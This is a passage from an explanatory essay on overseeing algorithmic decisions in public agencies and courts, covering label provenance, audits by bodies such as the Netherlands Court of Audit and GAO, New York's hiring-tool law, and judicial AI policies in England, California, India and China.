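The agency should record the origin of every label, including who supplied it, what evidence they used, and whether it came from an appeal, an official's approval or a random check. If investigators discover the forged employer letters, staff can then find the 100 false labels, remove them and retrain the model. Without these records, staff would have to recheck all 400 reversals, which would take about 133 hours at 20 minutes each. To keep the records, the agency has to enter more data and hold personal information for longer.

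Limiting how much the system learns from any one source is less reliable. Suppose 100 of 400 successful appeals were fraudulent and one representative handled them all, while an honest advice centre handled 40 of the genuine ones. If the agency uses no more than 10 reversals from each representative, the fraudulent share falls from 25% to 3.6% (10 of 280), but the agency also discards 30 genuine corrections. If the fraud ring splits its appeals evenly among ten representatives, the limit removes only genuine cases, and the fraudulent share rises to 27%. The agency would do better to have experts recheck cases above the limit before deciding whether to use them.

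Training on a random sample of cases that experts have decided offers stronger protection, because claimants can't choose to be in the sample. If the 100 forged claims are among 100,000 decisions, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one of them. That forgery may fool the experts too, but one case in 1,000 can't dominate what the model learns.

Delaying retraining gives investigators time to find fraud. If they exposed 70 of the 100 false appeals within six months, only 30 of the remaining 330 reversals (9%) would be fraudulent. But the faulty rule on part-time jobs causes 600 wrongful refusals a year, so a six-month delay would add 300. Staff should immediately correct any rule they already know is wrong, and delay only training on unchecked labels.

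Dividing duties protects against dishonest or pressured staff. A team that managers judge by its error rate might relabel 15 of the 50 mistakes in a random sample as "insufficient evidence", reducing the measured rate from 5% to 3.5%. The people who judge the sampled cases should therefore not report to the team that runs the system, and nobody should be able to both change a threshold and approve its release. This requires more staff and slows urgent repairs. It also offers little protection when senior officials order the change, as in the ICE case, because everyone in the chain may approve it.

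A public log of the notes an agency publishes with each change can help with that problem, provided someone outside the agency keeps a copy so officials can't alter it unnoticed. A log wouldn't have stopped ICE from removing the release recommendation, but it would have let lawyers and legislators challenge the removal sooner. Reuters reported the change a year after it took effect.

### Secrecy or openness

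Agencies often keep their criteria secret to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the criteria from past decisions. A fraud ring with 100 claims can compare results far more easily than a claimant with one. Hardt and colleagues accept, however, that some systems may need secrecy to work well.

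Secrecy also hides the agency's own mistakes. Evans and Koulish needed four years and repeated litigation to obtain the ICE tool's method. The department first told them it had no records responsive to some of their requests. When they saw the rules, they found that the tool wrongly treated people facing removal charges related to domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had excluded those charges. ICE told these people in its paperwork that they couldn't ask an immigration judge to review their detention, when they could. The agency also kept the tool's results from the judges, who were best placed to spot the error.

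An agency can publish some information about its decision system and withhold the rest. It should publish the eligibility rules, the options the system can recommend, the system's error rates and every change of policy. Claimants need this information to correct their files, and knowing the income limit doesn't help anyone forge a tax record. The agency can also announce that it checks one claim in 100 at random, because nobody can use that fact to avoid a check.

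The case for secrecy is stronger for test cases and the exact signals that trigger a fraud investigation, especially signals that are easy to fake. If investigators look for a certain phrase in employers' letters, publishing the phrase will mainly help forgers. An outsider with legal access should still be able to inspect these signals, because a secret list could also include nationality, or a threshold that somebody changed to meet a target.

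## Audits from outside the operating team

In an audit, people who do not build or run a system examine it against stated criteria. They might, for example, inspect the signals an agency uses to detect fraud but keeps secret. How much an audit achieves depends on who pays the auditors, what they can see and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Independence | Usual access | Power to compel change |
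|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's own reviewers, or its inspector general | Both work inside the agency, though American inspectors general also report to Congress | Wide | Reviewers can sometimes block a system; inspectors general recommend |
| National audit office | Reports to the legislature | Wide for government records, weaker for suppliers' software | Recommends |
| Commissioned private firm | The client usually chooses and pays it | Whatever the client allows | None, unless a law attaches consequences to the result |
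| Journalists and researchers | They choose their own subjects | Public documents, information requests and whatever an agency volunteers | None, except through publicity and lawsuits |

Reviewers rarely have both independence and power. An agency's own reviewers can stop a system quickly, but their managers may want it to continue. Inspectors general have more protection, but the president can dismiss them. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen, including the Pentagon's.

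National audit offices are harder to pressure, but they cannot order agencies to act. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that it made 35 recommendations on AI requirements to 19 agencies and that only ten of the agencies fully agreed. Agencies do sometimes comply. GAO records that the Pentagon carried out a 2022 recommendation on its AI strategy in November 2023.

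### What each level of access can show

The faulty rule at the invented benefits agency shows how much access matters. Suppose 3,000 people with two part-time jobs claim each year, and 2,400 of them are eligible. The system wrongly refuses 600 of those eligible, or 25%, but only about 4% of other eligible people.

An auditor who sees only documents can read the rules, the contract and the test reports. She might notice that nobody has tested the system on people with two jobs, but she can't find out how many of them it wrongly refuses. Documents can still reveal serious neglect. The criminologist Marc Schuilenburg read the official accountability document for a Dutch police tool that predicted violent behaviour. He says in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* that the document lacked proper information about the data, the weights,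 the validation and the control for bias. The tool's risk factors were ten years old and nobody had revisited them. The police have stopped using it.

An auditor who can query the system can invent 200 eligible claimants and enter each one twice, once with one job and once with two jobs that pay the same total. The system will probably refuse about 8 of the one-job claims and 50 of the two-job claims. The auditor doesn't need the code, and she knows the right answers because she wrote the claims. But invented people have no tax records, so this test can't detect faults in the salary data. It also doesn't show how many real claimants have two jobs, or what officials do with the system's output.

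An auditor who has the model, the data and the logs can study real decisions. In this case she would be misled if she relied on the logs alone, because the system refuses claimants with two jobs about as often as everyone else, at 40% (1,200 of 3,000) and 41% (39,800 of 97,000). She needs experts to decide some of the claims again. If they review 100 refusals from each group, they should find about 50 false refusals among people with two jobs and 6 among the others. If she did not suspect a problem with any particular group, she could draw 100 refusals from each of ten types of claimant, which would take about 330 hours to review at 20 minutes a file. She could then use the logs to list everyone the rule may have affected.

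### Auditing the controls

National audit offices more often check whether an agency has controls than whether its decisions are right. One example is *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's national audit office. The office chose algorithms that seemed risky or had a large effect on people, so six in nine is not the failure rate for the whole government.

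According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's full report, *Algoritmes getoetst*, the auditors asked each organisation to show how it limited each risk in a standard list. They read the documents, interviewed staff and looked at the models. At least two auditors then judged whether each control worked, and the whole team compared the results.

The three algorithms that passed were technically simple. One matched traffic fines to vehicle owners, one helped decide who was medically fit to drive, and one exchanged data to check benefit payments. At the other six organisations, managers did not know whether only authorised staff could open or change the algorithm and its data. The agency responsible for the quality of passport photographs had outsourced its algorithm without clear terms in the contract. It could not check whether the software still worked as intended, or whether it rejected people of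 some nationalities more often than others.

A system could pass this audit and still make many mistakes. Most of the organisations had not checked for bias, so the auditors could not rule it out. The agency that paid pandemic aid to businesses had not analysed the differences between what businesses requested and what it granted, so it was unclear whether its decisions were correct. To find out, auditors would have to decide some of the applications themselves.

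In the government's first response, the state secretary for digitalisation relied on insiders, asking the departments' own information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six algorithms during repairs. Their answers satisfied her that it was. Some organisations disputed the findings. The police objected that the auditors had applied general privacy law to their crime-prediction system, when a separate law governs police data. This was a fair objection to the privacy finding, but it didn't answer the criticism that the police had not checked the system for bias.

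The police dropped that system after about ten years of use. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, justice minister van Weel (2026) told parliament that it no longer met the standards of a new internal review process and that fixing it would take more effort than it was worth. The police had begun strengthening that process about 18 months earlier, more than two years after the audit. The police made the decision themselves, though the audit may have contributed to it.

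The Netherlands Court of Audit now examines about three algorithms a year, according to *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that 70 organisations listed 433 AI systems they were using or had used. Auditing them all at three a year would take about 144 years. Many don't need an audit, since 167 were experiments, but the organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of the 433. The auditors also found an incentive to classify systems as low risk, which would make it harder to choose which ones to audit.

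The 2026 work of the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) included iTrechter, a police tool that searches number-plate camera data for driving patterns that match a criminal profile. The tool alerts officers, who choose which alerts to follow. A public prosecutor approves each profile, which can run for no longer than a year. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 risks and concludes that the police control most of them well or partly.

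The highway team that the auditors studied does not record what its alerts lead to, so nobody can tell how many alerts officers follow, how many of those uncover a crime, how many innocent drivers they stop, or whether the tool works. The police had improved their controls since 2022 but had not carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires. In Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the auditors told parliament that the police had also taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which could occur if an innocent group often drives in a way that fits a profile.

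### Ten defence systems and three filled posts

GAO relied even more heavily on what agencies told it. Its *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the Pentagon applies its "Responsible AI" policy, which is meant to make systems safe and trustworthy. Ten parts of the department each answered questions about one use of AI. The uses, which included automatic target recognition and AI agents, differ greatly from benefit claims, but the questions about monitoring would suit any agency.

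*GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that seven of the ten respondents said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said theirs had not. Ten answers can't represent the department's 378 reported uses. The seven positive answers are also unverified promises, because GAO did not test the systems. The three "don't know" answers are more informative, because people who answer questions about a system should know whether anyone will monitor its outputs.

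The Pentagon's central office that should help them is short of staff. By February 2026, its Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill more during a reorganisation. A council where different parts of the department discuss common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during this gap. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) adds that the Air Force's respondent complained of a lack of transparency in suppliers' models. An auditor such as GAO would face the same obstacle, since the Pentagon can't share information that suppliers withhold from it.

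GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. The department agreed by email, but both recommendations were still open in late October 2026. When a department agrees to recommendations but does little, an audit office can only ask someone with more power to act. GAO therefore also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staff and collaboration that were still open.

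### Journalists inside Rotterdam's welfare model

Journalists have occasionally seen more of a model than official auditors did. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients' risk of fraud and choose whom to investigate. In 2021 the city's audit office warned that the model might use gender and residential area, according to Compact, a Dutch journal on IT auditing. The city suspended the model that year. The interior minister decided against a national investigation of local algorithms, partly because municipalities were responsible for their own.

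Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine WIRED, sent information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first released the source code used to train its model. Such code shows how developers built a model, but calculating a person's score also requires the trained model or the data. In autumn 2022 the city handed over the trained model and other technical documents. Getting everything the journalists needed took nearly two years.

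The model used 315 facts about each person and was trained on 12,707 past investigations. Once the journalists could run it, they changed one fact at a time and compared the scores. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. A caseworker meeting one of these people would have seen only a high score. The test did not show how many investigations were unjustified, because that also depends on what the investigators found.

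The journalists published their results in 2023, more than a year after the city stopped using the model, so their reconstruction couldn't protect anyone the model had flagged. It did give the public rare evidence of how such models treat people. Lighthouse Reports said that no other agency had been as forthcoming. Cities have an incentive to refuse access, because the city that opened its model attracted worldwide criticism that those that refused avoided. A legal duty to give researchers access would remove that incentive.

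### When the client pays the auditor

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The law covers companies rather than benefits offices, but it is one of the first tests of an audit requirement that governments could also apply to their own suppliers.

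The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Auditors calculate it for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but not for age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio. The ratio does not measure accuracy, so a tool that picked people at random would score close to 1.

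Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues reported in 2024 that only 18 of the 391 employers whose websites student investigators had checked had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The other 373 may not have broken the law. Some may not use such a tool, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its score is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrules human judgement. An employer can decide that its managers give the score less weight and skip the audit. American agencies can use much the same argument to avoid the "high-impact" label.

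The city did little to find out which employers were right. According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the responsible department received only two complaints about these tools in two years, but applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. The department had checked 32 companies and found one breach. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies, found 17 possible breaches, and recommended more active enforcement. So far, the law has mainly shown that compulsory audits need a regulator that checks which companies must have them.

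The employer or the tool's supplier chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules bar auditors who helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the company, but they allow the company to pay for the audit. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to choose the data and definitions that make the tool look best.

The best evidence on auditors' conflicts of interest comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own environmental auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't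 show how much each one mattered. Software is also harder to measure than pollution. But a government could easily copy the arrangement for AI systems by charging suppliers a fee and letting a regulator assign the auditors.

### Systems that change after the audit

GAO finished surveying the ten defence uses in August 2025 and published its report 14 months later, though it updated some details until March 2026. If the benefits agency released a new version of its system every quarter, a report with the same delay would describe a version four or five releases old. New York's yearly audits have a similar weakness, because a supplier can change its model soon after an audit.

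Matti Minkkinen and colleagues proposed continuous auditing of AI in 2022, borrowing the idea from financial auditing. Software would test a system automatically and almost in real time against the relevant rules, and auditors would see the results. At the benefits agency, this could work as follows:

1. The auditor has permanent read-only access to the decision log, including the version number of each decision.
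2. The auditor keeps a secret set of invented claims and runs it on every new version before release.
3. Every quarter, the auditor draws 250 decisions at random and has independent experts decide them again, which takes about 83 hours.

If a new version contained the faulty rule, refusals among the 200 invented claimants with two jobs would rise from about 8 to 50, and the auditor would see this the same day. A yearly audit might find the rule only after hundreds of people had lost their benefit. The auditor would still need the random sample, because the invented claims would not reveal a fault in the tax authority's salary data.

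An auditor with permanent access would hold sensitive records on every claimant, and a leak would affect all of them. If the auditor also had to approve each version, it would later be judging its own approvals, so it should report test results and leave the release decision to a named official. The contract must require the supplier to allow the tests. Someone must also read the results, and an office with only three of its ten posts filled might not have enough staff to do so.

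### Can audits replace the review of individual cases?

The argument for replacing case review with audits is strongest for faults like the rule on two part-time jobs. An official who approves every refusal would see a claimant with two part-time jobs in about one file in 34, usually with two minutes to review it, and would have little chance of noticing a pattern. Auditors can compare 100 of these files at once. Correcting the rule would prevent 600 false refusals a year, as many as the official is likely to catch by skimming all 41,000 files.

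But the correction helps only future claimants. If auditors found the rule 15 months after it entered the software, the agency would already have refused 750 eligible people. The audit report itself wouldn't get them any money. The agency would have to find and reopen their cases, which an audit office can only recommend. Someone who can't pay this month's rent also needs a decision before next year's audit.

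Audits also miss errors that have no pattern. The other 2,400 false refusals might each involve a different misunderstanding, such as counting the sister's deposit as income. A sample would show roughly how many of these errors there were, but not which claimants outside the sample they affected, so those people would still need an official who can hear their cases.

An agency with good audits could therefore reasonably stop having an official skim every refusal, but it should use the time saved to talk to people who dispute a refusal. The skimming took about 1,370 hours a year, enough to spend an hour each with 1,370 people, about twice as many as now appeal.

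## AI in the courts and the independence of judges

A claimant who still disagrees with an agency's decision after an official has heard her can challenge it in a tribunal or court. Judges there are starting to use AI for research and drafting, and someone must test and correct those tools too. A ministry may change how its own officials decide claims, but it must not tell a judge how to rule, especially in a case against the government.

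### How software could give a ministry influence over rulings

Whoever maintains a drafting tool picks the test cases, defines a good draft, and chooses which of the judges' edits to use in the next round of training. Suppose that 100 of the 680 appeals against the invented benefits agency are close cases, and that the tribunal would normally decide 50 of them for the claimant. After the ministry updates the tool, it drafts all 100 rulings in the agency's favour. If the draft changes the judge's mind in a fifth of the 50 cases that claimants would have won, 10 more people lose. Nobody has instructed any judge, and nobody could detect the change from the results, because the number of claimants who win could differ by up to about 14 between two years by chance alone.

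The ministry might not intend this. It might reward short drafts to clear a backlog, and rulings that uphold a refusal may be shorter. Suppliers also have their own interests, since most large AI companies are sometimes defendants.

Judges could run the tool themselves, but few know how to measure an error rate, and hearing cases leaves them little time for the work. A senior judge who controls the drafting tool could also influence every junior judge who uses it. Under the Bangalore Principles, an international code of judicial conduct, judges should be independent of their colleagues as well as of the government.

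### England and Wales: approval by a judge's committee

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, sets out a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI supports judges' decisions but does not replace them. AI must not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess the legal, ethical, operational and security issues before any new product or use goes ahead.

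Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use in their work. They may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. The judiciary has run pilots on summaries, transcripts, redaction, chronologies and document analysis, partly to learn how much checking each needs. The amount will vary a lot. A judge can check a chronology against the dated documents, but to be sure that a summary of 2,000 pages leaves nothing out, the judge must read them all, which takes about 67 hours at two minutes a page.

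The government is also involved in judges' use of AI. In December 2025 a justice minister, Baroness Levitt, told parliament that the independent judiciary had its own procedures and policies on AI (Parallel Parliament, *Courts*, 2025). The following June, her ministry planned to trial AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. Scottish Legal News reports that the assistants would analyse case material, research the law and identify cases ready for trial. The last task bears on judges' own work, because in England they are responsible for deciding when a case is heard, and a defendant may be in prison while waiting.

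The position statement covers the judiciary's work with the ministry, so the steering group has a basis for scrutinising these assistants. Approval before launch won't be enough if the ministry or a supplier can later change the model. The group will need the same safeguards a benefits agency needs from its supplier, including fixed versions, notice of changes and the right to test each change.

### California: a tool that few parties know about

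In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began piloting software from Learned Hand, a company that combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reports that six judges and their research attorneys mainly use it to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. In Riverside County, seven court attorneys have access and mostly use it to draft research memos. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) cites Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, as saying that courts in ten states, including Michigan's Supreme Court, use the software.

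The Los Angeles court evaluates the tool every quarter and says it holds the tool to the standards it sets for a law clerk, such as accurate research, sound analysis and neutral writing. Officials would not describe in detail how they would decide whether the tool is safe for criminal and family cases, and Riverside has set no criteria for expansion. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May.

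The $314,000 Los Angeles contract already allows the tool to be used for criminal motions to exclude evidence and for motions by convicted people seeking relief. Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs a judicial technology committee, said she had only recently learned that the tool might be used beyond civil cases. She explained that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. Those limits presumably protect judges' impartiality, but they also left administrators and a supplier to agree on which rulings the software might one day help write.

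Both courts refused to say whether the parties know that the tool is being tested on their cases. The Los Angeles court said it tests only motions that judges have already decided, although the contract permits testing on live cases. Under both courts' policies, a judge has to disclose the use of AI only if AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who rewrites one paragraph of an AI draft doesn't have to disclose it.

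One Los Angeles judge feared that colleagues who saw the tool's tentative decision would "get stuck to that initial analysis". In the trials with bail scores, seeing a recommendation changed some judges' decisions, which supports a milder version of this worry. Clerks' first drafts may sway a judge just as much, but a biased clerk affects one judge's cases, while a biased tool affects those of every judge who uses it.

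### When a judge allegedly lets AI decide

A losing party who thinks a judge simply signed the software's ruling will find it hard to sue the judge. In August 2026, the US federal judge Gloria Navarro dismissed *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a litigant accused a Nevada state judge of relying wholly on AI. The litigant argued that a ruling made without human thought is not a "judicial act", so judges' absolute immunity from damages claims should not apply. In the decision, quoted in Reason, Navarro considered the type of act, not how the judge had carried it out. She held that immunity applied because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the case was pending before that judge.

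Navarro did not decide whether the allegation was true. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who wrote the Reason article, points out that litigants can still raise such objections on appeal or in disciplinary proceedings.

The ruling is sensible, because immunity lets judges make unpopular decisions without fear of being sued, and an exception for AI would encourage losing parties to claim that a judge had used it. But the ruling also limits how far judges are accountable for AI output, though official statements call them "fully accountable" for it. In practice, judges answer to appeal courts and disciplinary bodies, which can act only if somebody finds out what happened.

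### India's draft rules

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* specify in much more detail who checks what. A committee headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha prepared them, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court*, and the court published them for comment in June. They were still a draft in late November, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran described them.

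Under the draft, committees of judges would oversee AI in the Supreme Court and each High Court. Courts could use a system only for its approved purpose, so moving a tool from civil to criminal cases would require separate approval with recorded reasons. Each system would undergo continuous monitoring and periodic technical, legal and ethical audits. The findings would determine whether courts keep using it, which would give the auditors more power than most national audit offices have. The draft also provides for a public register of tools and a database of AI incidents.

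The Supreme Court's draft regulations would bar judges from using AI alone to reach a judgment, set a sentence or assess a witness's credibility, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations* reports that the draft also bars the use of AI to predict bail outcomes. Officials could not excuse a harmful decision by blaming the tool's opacity or a hallucination (plausible but false output).

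However, the draft has a loophole. It requires officials to take reasonable care to verify AI output, but lets the responsible official waive verification by recording reasons in writing. An overloaded judge could paste the same reason into every file.

India's National Informatics Centre, a government agency within the electronics and IT ministry, developed the legal research assistant described in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). Judges may approve the tool, but they would depend on the agency's engineers to repair it, even though Indian governments are parties to a large share of the country's court cases.

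### A private AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, has gone further than these courts. In November 2025 it launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to settle on documents alone. It trained the system on more than 1,500 past construction awards. The system summarises each side's case and, once the parties have checked the summary, assesses the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award.

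Courts could copy the step in which parties check the summary. The claimant who had her sister's money in her account would notice immediately if the summary left this out, but a judge might never know.

The other safeguards are weaker than in a court. The association supplies the system, evaluates it and earns fees from its use. Outsiders can't easily check the results because awards are usually private. American courts can set an award aside only on narrow grounds such as fraud or evident bias, so an ordinary mistake of law normally stands. Companies can accept these terms in return for a cheaper and faster decision, but the same terms would be hard to defend for a benefit claimant, who can't choose her tribunal.

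### China's smart courts: feedback aimed at the judge

Some Chinese courts have used software that compares a judge's draft judgment with decisions in similar cases and issues a warning if the draft departs too far from them. In some of these courts, the warning also goes to the judge's superiors. *Automating Fairness?* (2021), by Stern, Liebman and colleagues, warned that such systems could shift power from individual judges to court leaders and technology companies.

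A warning that a sentence differs sharply from those in similar cases can be useful, because people who commit similar offences should receive similar sentences, and an extreme sentence may be due to a slip or a bribe. But the software can't distinguish a mistake from a judge's good reason for treating an unusual case differently. A judge whose superiors see the warnings has a reason to avoid them by adjusting the sentence, and the software then compares later cases with the adjusted sentence.

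Suppose judges would choose sentences spread evenly between 12 and 36 months for a certain offence. The average is 24 months, and the average distance from it is six months. Each year the software warns judges about any draft sentence that is further from the average than the previous year's average distance, and judges avoid the warning by moving to the nearest sentence it allows. In the first year, every sentence falls between 18 and 30 months. The average distance drops to 4.5 months, which becomes the second year's limit. The third year's limit is about 3.7 months. The range keeps shrinking even though neither the offences nor the judges' views have changed.

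In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court stated that AI results are only for reference and that judges may stop using the tools. This helps little if judges' superiors still receive the warnings. A safer design would show the comparison only to the judge, after the judge has recorded a provisional decision. France, by contrast, made it a crime in 2019 to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide. The ban protects judges from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from identifying judges who treat one group more harshly than others.

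### Language models and judges on the same case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, but precedent had no detectable effect on them. The opposite was true of GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make it behave more like the judges, but none worked.

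*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested newer models on a dispute over a car accident that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. The main issue was which state's law applied. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the judges.

These models are old, so lack of legal skill is becoming a weaker objection to AI in court. But both experiments used short, tidy files in which the researchers had set the facts, while real judges must also decide which witness to believe and notice what is missing from the file. In some versions of the accident case, the judges had to apply a flexible standard, under which a departure from the expected answer isn't clearly an error.

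The models' consistency matters as much to judicial independence as their accuracy. Sixty-one judges who disagree are hard to steer, but a supplier could use one update to change every draft that a widely used model writes.

### Appeal as the courts' own correction

Courts can already correct judges through appeals, without involving a ministry. A higher court can reverse a ruling that misstates the law, cites an invented case or results from an unfair procedure. Its decision usually binds the courts below, so one appeal can prevent many later mistakes. This is a big advantage over how an agency handles an error when it quietly pays one claimant and leaves its software unchanged.

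Appeals are less good at correcting factual errors, because higher courts usually defer to the first judge's findings. Higher courts may also disagree about how to deal with AI errors. Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* describes an Indian case in which a trial court relied on precedents that AI had fabricated. The High Court let the order stand because it thought the judge had applied the right legal principles, but the Supreme Court said that a decision based on fake precedents would be misconduct, not merely an error.

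Few cases reach an appeal. An appeal costs money, has a deadline, often needs permission and can take years, so hardly anyone appeals over a small sum. Some parties settle, and others don't know that AI had a part in the ruling. Even a successful appeal corrects the order but not the software, unless the court reports the fault to whoever maintains the tool. India's proposed incident database would give courts a place to report such faults.

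Appeals also lose much of their value if both levels use the same model. Suppose the benefits agency and the tribunal share a model, and 300 wrongly refused people appeal each year. Assume the model repeats its mistake in 60% of their cases, the rate at which Kim and colleagues found different models choosing the same wrong answer. The tribunal then starts with 180 wrong drafts. If its members catch a fifth of these, as the agency's own reviewer did, 144 eligible people lose and 156 win. The share of all 680 appeals that succeed falls from 44% to 23%.

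If a tenth of the 144 appeal again, a higher court will receive about 14 cases, and its AI drafts may contain the same mistake. Using a different company's model at each level would help only partly, because the models make some of the same errors. At least one level of court should therefore have judges who form their own view before they read any AI draft.

### Could case law stop changing?

Judges change the law as well as apply it. In October 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court changed its position on childcare benefit cases. A model trained on earlier rulings would have continued to draft rulings for full repayment, and testers who compared its drafts with past judgments would have rated it highly.

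Even when judges draft with AI, parliament can still change a rule at any time, and a supreme court can still reject an old precedent. Software could even speed up the change, because a new instruction would reach every judge's drafting tool the next day, while some human judges might keep applying the old rule out of habit.

The law would not freeze, because courts could still overrule old decisions, but they can do so only in cases that reach them. Higher courts often learn that a rule is causing trouble because lower judges disagree about it or try a new argument. Suppose one judge in 20 would accept a new argument. If lawyers raise it in 100 cases, there is less than a 1% chance that no judge accepts it. If AI drafts based on old rulings reduce the share to one in 200, that chance rises to 61%. Parliament may not change the rule either, since it has little time for narrow legal questions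 that affect a few hundred people.

To reduce this problem, a drafting tool could present the best argument for each side before it suggests an outcome, and mark any argument that no earlier ruling has addressed. Judges should then write the first ruling on that argument without a draft from the tool. Following precedent is still right in most cases, because people need to know how the law will apply to them.

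### Who should evaluate a court's tools?

A board of judges, like England's steering group, limits ministers' influence and can tell whether a draft states the law correctly. Its weakness is that testing takes a lot of judges' time. If two judges each spent an hour on each of 300 test cases for every new version, four versions a year would take 2,400 hours, the work of one and a half full-time judges. A board without that time would probably rely on the supplier's own test results.

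An independent court technology body could employ engineers and statisticians to do this work. The legislature would have to protect its budget, because a ministry that can cut the money can still apply pressure. Small countries may struggle to staff it. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) argues for a secure, judiciary-controlled environment in which judges can test leading models. The technology body could run this environment, so that judges could try new tools without putting confidential files into a public chatbot.

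Public test sets would let lawyers, researchers and losing parties check a supplier's claims. But suppliers can train on published answers, and answers taken from old rulings carry over any mistakes in them. Motions that judges have already decided, which Los Angeles says it uses, are a good source of test cases because the judges wrote those rulings without the tool. Where the tool and the original ruling disagree, a panel should decide which is right without knowing which answer came from the tool.

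The best arrangement would combine all three. The independent body would run the tests and hold the judges' edits, so that neither the ministry nor senior judges could see how a particular judge uses the tool. A panel of judges from different levels would settle disputed legal answers. The body would publish some test cases and keep others secret. It should also run the old and new versions of the tool on the same files before every update. In the example of the 100 close appeals, this comparison would show that every draft now favoured the agency, long before anyone could see it in the tribunal's results.
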